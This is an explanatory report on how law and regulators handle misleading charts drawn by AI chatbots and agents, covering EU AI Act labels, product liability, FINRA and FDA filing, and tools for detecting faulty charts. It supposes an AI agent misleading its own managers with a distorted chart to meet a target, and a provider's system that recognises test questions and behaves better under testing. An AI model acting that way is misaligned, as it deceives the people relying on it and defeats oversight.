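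When a company's own AI agent gives its managers a misleading chart, the company is in effect both speaker and audience. The reasoning that makes a business responsible for its chatbot would make the agent's report the company's statement to itself, and no investor, patient, customer or voter has seen it. The company could dismiss or sue an employee who drew the chart to deceive the managers, because employees owe duties to their employer, but an AI agent has no such duties. The company can sue the vendor under their contract, though the contract often limits the vendor's liability. It might also have a claim if the vendor falsely advertised the agent's reports as reliable.

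Outside rules begin to apply when the figures leave the company. If the managers repeat the claim in a prospectus, the company can be liable to buyers under section 11 whether or not the managers believed it. Under Rule 10b-5, their honest belief would normally defeat a lawsuit, because the agent's pursuit of its target doesn't count as a person's intent.

In the United States, companies that report to the SEC must keep accurate books and adequate accounting controls, so a company that lets an AI agent produce margin figures without any checks may break the law before it publishes anything. This duty doesn't cover satisfaction scores, because they aren't accounting records.

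### Labels under the EU AI Act

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is the best-known new rule on AI-generated content. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, it contains four duties:

- Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.
- Providers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video.
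- Deployers must tell people when they use systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.
- Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

All of this has applied since 2 August 2026, except that providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. A July 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems but, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, kept the August date for Article 50. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

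These duties fit charts badly. An infographic from an image generator clearly needs a machine-readable mark. But the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt source code and the output of simple data processing, such as a rendered frame. If a chatbot writes code and a plotting program draws the bars, the provider could argue that the picture needs no mark. The guidelines give no example of a chart, so the question is open.

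The requirement to label deepfakes almost certainly doesn't cover an ordinary chart. A deepfake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and in its guidelines the European Commission interprets "entities" as living beings such as animals, so a company doesn't count. A fake photograph of a polling firm's printed report might qualify, because the report is an object. The guidelines' examples of deepfakes include an AI-generated advertising image that makes a product look better than it is. An advertiser therefore has to label an AI-generated picture that makes its toothpaste look better than it is, but not a bar chart that exaggerates the toothpaste's results. Ordinary advertising law forbids both if they mislead.

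A required mark or label shows how the content was made, not whether it is accurate. Suppose a chatbot cuts the axis on 10 of every 100 bar charts and the provider marks all 100. A marked chart still has a one in ten chance of having a cut axis. The guidelines also state that a label should not influence a decision on whether the content is illegal under other rules.

Someone who posts a distorted AI chart as a hobby has no duty to label it, because the AI Act excludes purely personal, non-professional use. heise online's *AI Transparency* (2026) reported that under the May draft of the guidelines, people would have to label private content on social platforms if it could influence political opinion. The final guidelines instead give deepfakes that individuals post on social media in a personal capacity as an example of excluded use. But someone who regularly earns money from posting counts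 as a professional.

The managers with the misleading agent get slightly more. The European Commission expects agents to identify themselves as AI to the people instructing them, both at key steps, including when they report, and when they rely on the output of other AI systems. The managers would know that software wrote the report, which they already knew, but not that its chart left out the 47%.

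### Data protection and product liability

The accuracy principle in EU data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that isn't. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb relied on it in a complaint about ChatGPT, which had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure. In Britain the principle also covers misleading presentation, because the Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact".

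But personal data means information about an identifiable living person, so a company's margin, a drug's response rate and a party's poll share don't qualify. A chart of two named candidates' support arguably does. The trailing candidate could then complain that the bars misrepresent a fact about them, but a voter who believed the chart could not, because the voter has no right to accurate data about somebody else.

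The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and expressly covers software and AI systems. Claimants must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but a court can presume some of these if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. That would help a claimant trying to explain why a chatbot drew a particular chart.

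The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the investor who bought an overpriced share and the shopper who overpaid have no claim under it. The voter who chose badly has no claim either. Of the four, only a patient who was physically harmed could claim.

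Even the patient faces an obstacle, because the new directive's preamble states that information is not a product. The Court of Justice took a similar view under the older directive in *Krone* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the newspaper wasn't a defective product, because the bad advice wasn't part of the physical paper.

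A provider would compare its chatbot's answer to the horseradish column. The patient would reply that drawing charts is a function of the software, and that a charting function that exaggerates differences is defective, like a faulty blood-pressure app. The directive's text allows both arguments, and courts will have to decide between them.

### Proposals for closing the gaps

Some proposals would extend existing regulation to general-purpose chatbots. The Mills Review's first recommendation is to ["secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter"](FCA), the boundary around activities that need the regulator's authorisation.

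The FCA review gives three reasons. Chatbots influence decisions from outside the perimeter, regulated firms carry duties that their unregulated rivals don't, and paid placement and referral fees may become established in chatbots before regulators respond. According to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026), the FCA planned to review the perimeter within three to six months. The Treasury defines the perimeter, so it would decide on any change.

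The review also gives the main arguments for caution. Only about 9% of British consumers get regulated financial advice, and chatbots could help many of the others. Mills's team hadn't seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business. Moving the boundary would also do little about the two bars unless the rules then covered plain information as well as personal recommendations. Rules that broad would be hard to confine to chatbots, since newspapers and websites publish the same kind of chart.

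Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee have asked the SEC for its views on investment advice given through AI agents and raised the accountability of AI developers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Congress could narrow the publisher's exclusion so that it no longer covered answers written for one person, but it would then face the constitutional problem that the majority in *Lowe* avoided by reading the exclusion broadly. A duty to register before answering questions about shares would be more vulnerable to a constitutional challenge than a penalty for misleading answers.

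Other proposals would create a duty regardless of subject. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford found that duties of truthfulness in EU law mostly bind particular sectors, professions and public bodies. They proposed a legal duty for providers to build models that tell the truth. Their main concern was "careless speech", confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or missing context, whose small harms add up. The chart with the cut axis fits that description quite well, and the duty would cover all four users.

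Because such a duty is so broad, it would revive the dispute over who decides what is true, and in the United States it would probably fail where it touched politics. Providers might respond by refusing to draw charts on contested subjects, which would leave voters with less information. Supporters can answer that requiring reasonable care in building a system is different from penalizing each wrong answer.

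In 2022 the European Commission proposed a more modest measure, the AI Liability Directive. It would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in ordinary damages claims over AI systems, including claims for financial loss where national law allows them. It wouldn't have created a new duty to draw charts accurately, so it would have helped the shopper only if national law already recognised the claim. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

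Barata Mir (2026), in *The Use Of Generative Ai In Advertising*, argues for technology-neutral rules and warns against adding burdens that fall hardest on small companies. He points out that EU law already forbids misleading advertising, whatever tool the advertiser used. That answers calls for special rules on AI-made advertisements well, but it doesn't help the four users, because none of them saw an advertisement. Neutrality also makes any new rule harder to justify. If the law punished a chatbot's provider for the two bars but not a blogger who drew the same chart by hand, lawmakers would need a reason other than the chart itself, such as the number of people who rely on chatbots or the absence of an editor.

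Legislators could also regulate only how AI systems draw charts. The EU's 2010 rules for fund documents already prescribed a linear scale and an axis at 0% for one kind of bar chart. A similar default for bar charts that AI systems draw for the public, which users could switch off, would be easy to build and wouldn't require anyone to decide which broadband company is better. It would fix the two bars in all four versions but not the missing 47%, because starting the axis at zero doesn't determine which years the reader needs to see.

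## How could anyone detect and prove a misleading chart that one person saw?

Even if a law required AI systems to start bar charts at zero, someone would have to notice when a system didn't. Enforcement has usually begun with a fixed advertisement that many people saw, so anyone could save a copy and complain. A chatbot draws a chart for one user, who may not save a copy, and the next person to ask the same question may get a different chart.

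### How regulators collect advertisements

American drug companies must send the FDA each promotional piece when they first use it, attached to Form 2253, whose instructions ask for specimens of the piece itself. For a drug that the FDA approved early under its accelerated programme, the deadline changes after 120 days on the market. The company must then normally submit material at least 30 days before using it, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Promotional materials* section. The FDA should therefore have a copy of every advertised survival curve, whether or not a doctor complains.

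Brokerage firms must normally file any retail communication that promotes a particular mutual fund with FINRA within ten business days of first use. If it ranks the fund by the firm's own method or compares it with other funds, they must file it ten business days before first use. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), staff reviewed 177,399 communications from 593 firms between 2023 and 2025. They found fault with 10% of those filed after use, 24% of those filed before use, and 69% of those filed before use by firms in their first year.

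Brokers must also keep their business communications for at least three years, and investment advisers must keep their advertisements for five. FINRA's Rule 2210 requires firms to record the source of any statistical table, chart or graph in a retail communication. This duty doesn't extend to correspondence, so a firm whose AI tool draws a chart for one customer must keep the chart but doesn't have to record where its numbers came from.

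The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms keep each advertisement they carry in a public, searchable archive until a year after it last appeared. A chatbot answer that no advertiser paid for does not go into these archives.

In the EU, a court or authority can demand that a trader prove its factual claims, which makes it much easier to challenge a number. If a broadband company's assistant tells a customer that 44% of the company's customers are very satisfied, the company can be made to produce the survey. But the court or authority must first know that the assistant gave that answer.

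### When every chart is new

Form 2253 is designed for promotional pieces that exist before they are submitted. The FDA faced a similar problem with social media, and its 2014 draft guidance let companies submit a monthly list of the sites where they were taking part in live discussions. If the FDA couldn't open a site, the company was to send the content, with screenshots. Under the same approach, a drug company with a chatbot would send the FDA patients' conversations about their illnesses every month.

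Volume is a problem for FINRA. A tool that draws 10,000 charts a week would produce as many charts in about 18 weeks as FINRA receives filings in three years. In 2025, FINRA's staff took an average of 15 business days to review a communication filed after use, and a customer may have bought the fund by then.

Templates offer a partial solution. FINRA's *Frequently Asked Questions About Advertising Regulation* explains that a firm needn't refile a fact sheet if it has only updated the statistics in a template already on file with FINRA. A firm could file one chart design with a fixed axis and fixed periods, and let its AI tool fill in the numbers. The exemption wouldn't suit a tool that designs each chart from scratch.

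In July 2026 FINRA proposed to drop the requirement that a senior employee approve nearly all promotional retail communications in advance, and it took comments until 11 September. Each firm would instead decide, based on risk, which ones need approval. Firms should consider, among other factors, whether a communication contains performance data or comparisons and whether it appears tailored to one person, so a personalised chart of returns would count as riskier on both grounds. Firms would have to keep evidence that they had followed their own procedures. Arroyave supports the change but objected that the proposal concentrates on reviewing communications and neglects the earlier step of capturing them.

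### One bad chart, an error rate or a failure to test

Claimants in the chatbot cases used very few answers to prove what the systems had written. Moffatt had a screenshot of Air Canada's chatbot. The consumer association that sued Aesthetify relied on three replies from one day, and the Munich publishers relied on two AI Overviews. The case against OpenAI concerned one journalist's conversation. None of these rulings depended on how often the system went wrong, and the companies mostly disputed their responsibility for the words rather than whether their systems had produced them.

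A screenshot of a chart may be easier to dispute now that anyone can make a convincing fake with an image generator. The company's log would settle the dispute if the company kept one. A regulator could also avoid relying on any single chart.

| What the regulator tries to prove | Main evidence | Where it might be enough | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One misleading chart | A screenshot or the company's log | EU ban on misleading practices; FINRA's content standards | The company calls it a rare fault, and the penalty is likely to be small |
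| A high error rate | Repeated test questions; the company's own tests | FTC cases, especially over advertised accuracy | Test questions may differ from real ones |
| A failure to test | Procedures, test records, emails | FINRA's supervision rules; negligence under section 17(a)(2) | Someone must have a duty to test |

A common fault is easy to find by testing. If an assistant cuts the axis on 10% of its bar charts, 50 test questions have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one cut axis (1 − 0.9^50). Measuring the rate takes more tests. Ten cut axes in 100 tests are consistent with a true rate from about 6% to 17%, while 100 in 1,000 narrow it to between 8% and 12%. If 300 tests produce no faults, the rate is probably below 1%, but a tool that draws 10,000 charts a week could still produce nearly 100 bad ones each week.

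It isn't obvious whether the rate that matters in law is the share of all users who were misled or the share of those who saw the misleading chart. The FTC asks whether a claim would mislead a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), a federal appeals court thought it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15% of buyers, or even 10%. Suppose 10% of an assistant's users get a chart with a cut axis and, as in the Yang studies, about 83.5% of them see the difference as larger than it is. The assistant has then misled about 8% of all its users, but about 83.5% of those who saw the bad chart. The company would prefer the first figure, but the regulator has the better argument for using the second, because people who received a sound chart never saw the misleading one.

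Repeated tests can also expose bias that can't be seen in a single chart. Mahbub and colleagues compared AI models' answers to paired charts of the same data, and a regulator could similarly pair questions by asking an assistant to chart two companies' scores, then swapping the names and asking again. If the assistant cut the axis in 60 of 200 charts where its sponsor led but in only 20 of 200 where the sponsor trailed, the gap would be about five times its standard error, which chance would almost never produce.

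A regulator that alleges a failure to test needs the company's internal records but not the chart itself. The FTC can order companies to supply information without first accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they tested and monitored the chatbots. It could ask the same about charts. However, providers of general-purpose chatbots mostly have no legal duty to test the charts their chatbots produce, so an admission that they hadn't would seldom prove a violation by itself.

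### Can software find the bad charts?

Regulators already use AI to search published advertising. The ASA's Active Ad Monitoring system collects online advertisements, picks out those likely to break the advertising code and passes them to staff. It processed 28 million advertisements in 2024. When the FDA began its campaign against misleading drug advertising in September 2025, it said it was using AI to find and review advertisements. Neither regulator can scan private conversations this way, though either could send a chatbot test questions and scan the replies.

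Scanning for misleading charts requires software that can recognise them. Tonglet and colleagues tested this on Misviz, their collection of real charts, which covers 12 types of fault. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 correctly sorted 84% of the test charts into misleading and sound, but a program that labelled every chart misleading would have scored about 69%, because that share of them were. The model caught 94% of the misleading charts but also flagged about 38% of the sound ones, a figure calculated from its scores.

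Those false alarms matter much more outside the collection, where misleading charts are presumably rarer. If 50 of every 1,000 charts online were misleading, a checker with the same error rates would flag 47 of them along with about 366 sound charts. Only about one flag in nine would be right, so a person would have to look at each flagged chart. The models found it harder to name the faults, and the best one, OpenAI's o3, identified exactly the right faults in 59% of the misleading charts.

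Tonglet and colleagues also wrote a *linter*, a program that applies fixed rules to a chart's axis data. On computer-generated charts, where it had the exact data, 99.7% of its flags were right, but it caught only 52% of the misleading charts because its rules cover six of the 12 faults. On real charts, where another program had to read the axis from the image, it caught 20%, and 63% of its flags were right, a lower share than random flagging would get.

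If a chatbot draws a chart by writing code, its provider has the exact axis data and can run such rules before the user sees the chart. Detection is harder for a regulator who has only a screenshot.

*MisVisFix* (Das and Mueller, 2025) reports much higher scores for a system that combines GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 to find a chart's faults, explain them and redraw the chart. In a test on 360 misleading charts and 90 sound ones, the system found 98% of the faults, and 94% of the faults it reported were real, for a combined score (F1) of 0.96. The same models scored 0.69 without the system's detailed instructions.

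The test favoured the system because the instructions listed all 74 types of fault from Lo and colleagues' work, which was also the source of the misleading charts. The system did almost as well on selective data (0.93) as on cut axes (0.98), which is surprising because the image doesn't show the missing years. This may be because the collection contains cases where somebody had already noticed a problem, perhaps because the chart itself looked odd.

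*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* (Seto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on 2,855 misleading charts and 285 corrected ones, with neutral instructions. The models read charts better than people do, but they were unreliable at finding faults in them. On the corrected charts, Claude Opus 4.5 flagged 250 faults that weren't there, GPT-5.2 Pro flagged 418 and Gemini 3 Flash 625. All three did badly on line charts with cherry-picked data. Claude was the best of the three overall, but cherry-picking was also the fault it most often flagged by mistake. Stronger models have come out since.

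Better methods help, as do better models. *Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker built around a small open model. One part inspects enlarged pictures of the axes and legend without seeing the user's question, so the question can't influence what it finds. Another part reads the printed numbers, and a third reconciles their findings. Accuracy on questions about misleading charts rose from 46% to 74%, and the system also improved on ordinary charts.

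Software needs different information for each kind of fault:

| Fault | What the checker needs |
|---|---|
| Cut or upside-down axis, bar that contradicts its label, slices that exceed 100% | The image, or preferably the code |
| Missing margin of error | The sample size and the method |
| Invented figure | The original source |
| Conveniently chosen period | The full data, and a judgment about which years matter |

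There is some hope for the last two. Companies that report to the SEC file their accounts in a machine-readable format, so a program could look up a margin, find that 46% should be 44%, and detect that a chart beginning with a 40% margin leaves out the previous year's 47%. It couldn't check a private satisfaction survey this way.

A warning is also a poor substitute for a corrected chart. According to *Guardrail Selection in Line Charts to Contextualize Persuasive Visualizations* (2026), interventions against misleading charts work only if viewers are already sceptical and trust the intervention. This is a reason to check charts before a chatbot shows them.

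### Logs and privacy

Brokers' record-keeping duties cover what their chatbots write, according to Plyler (2025), *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI*. For customers' questions, FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists prompt logging among practices that firms "may want to consider", according to Archive Intel. Archive Intel is an archiving company and would gain from a stricter reading, so its caution is credible. Without the question, nobody can tell whether the chatbot exaggerated a fund's lead on its own or the customer asked for a chart that did.

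For general-purpose chatbots, a duty to keep everything would be far more intrusive. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. This conflict reached court in the copyright litigation that *The New York Times* and others brought against OpenAI. In 2025, a magistrate judge ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, and she later ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. A regulator investigating charts could ask for a much smaller sample, but removing names doesn't always hide a user's identity.

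Test questions avoid this problem because they involve no real user, but a provider could recognise them and answer them more carefully. Volkswagen similarly programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. A small sample of charts given to real users would show whether the test results were typical.

A provider could also keep the chart and discard the conversation. The record would contain the plotted values, their source, the axis limits, the date and the model version, but not the user's name. The chart would carry a reference number that the user could quote in a complaint. The provider might still answer that the user had asked for a chart that exaggerated the gap, and the user could then decide whether to disclose the conversation to prove otherwise.
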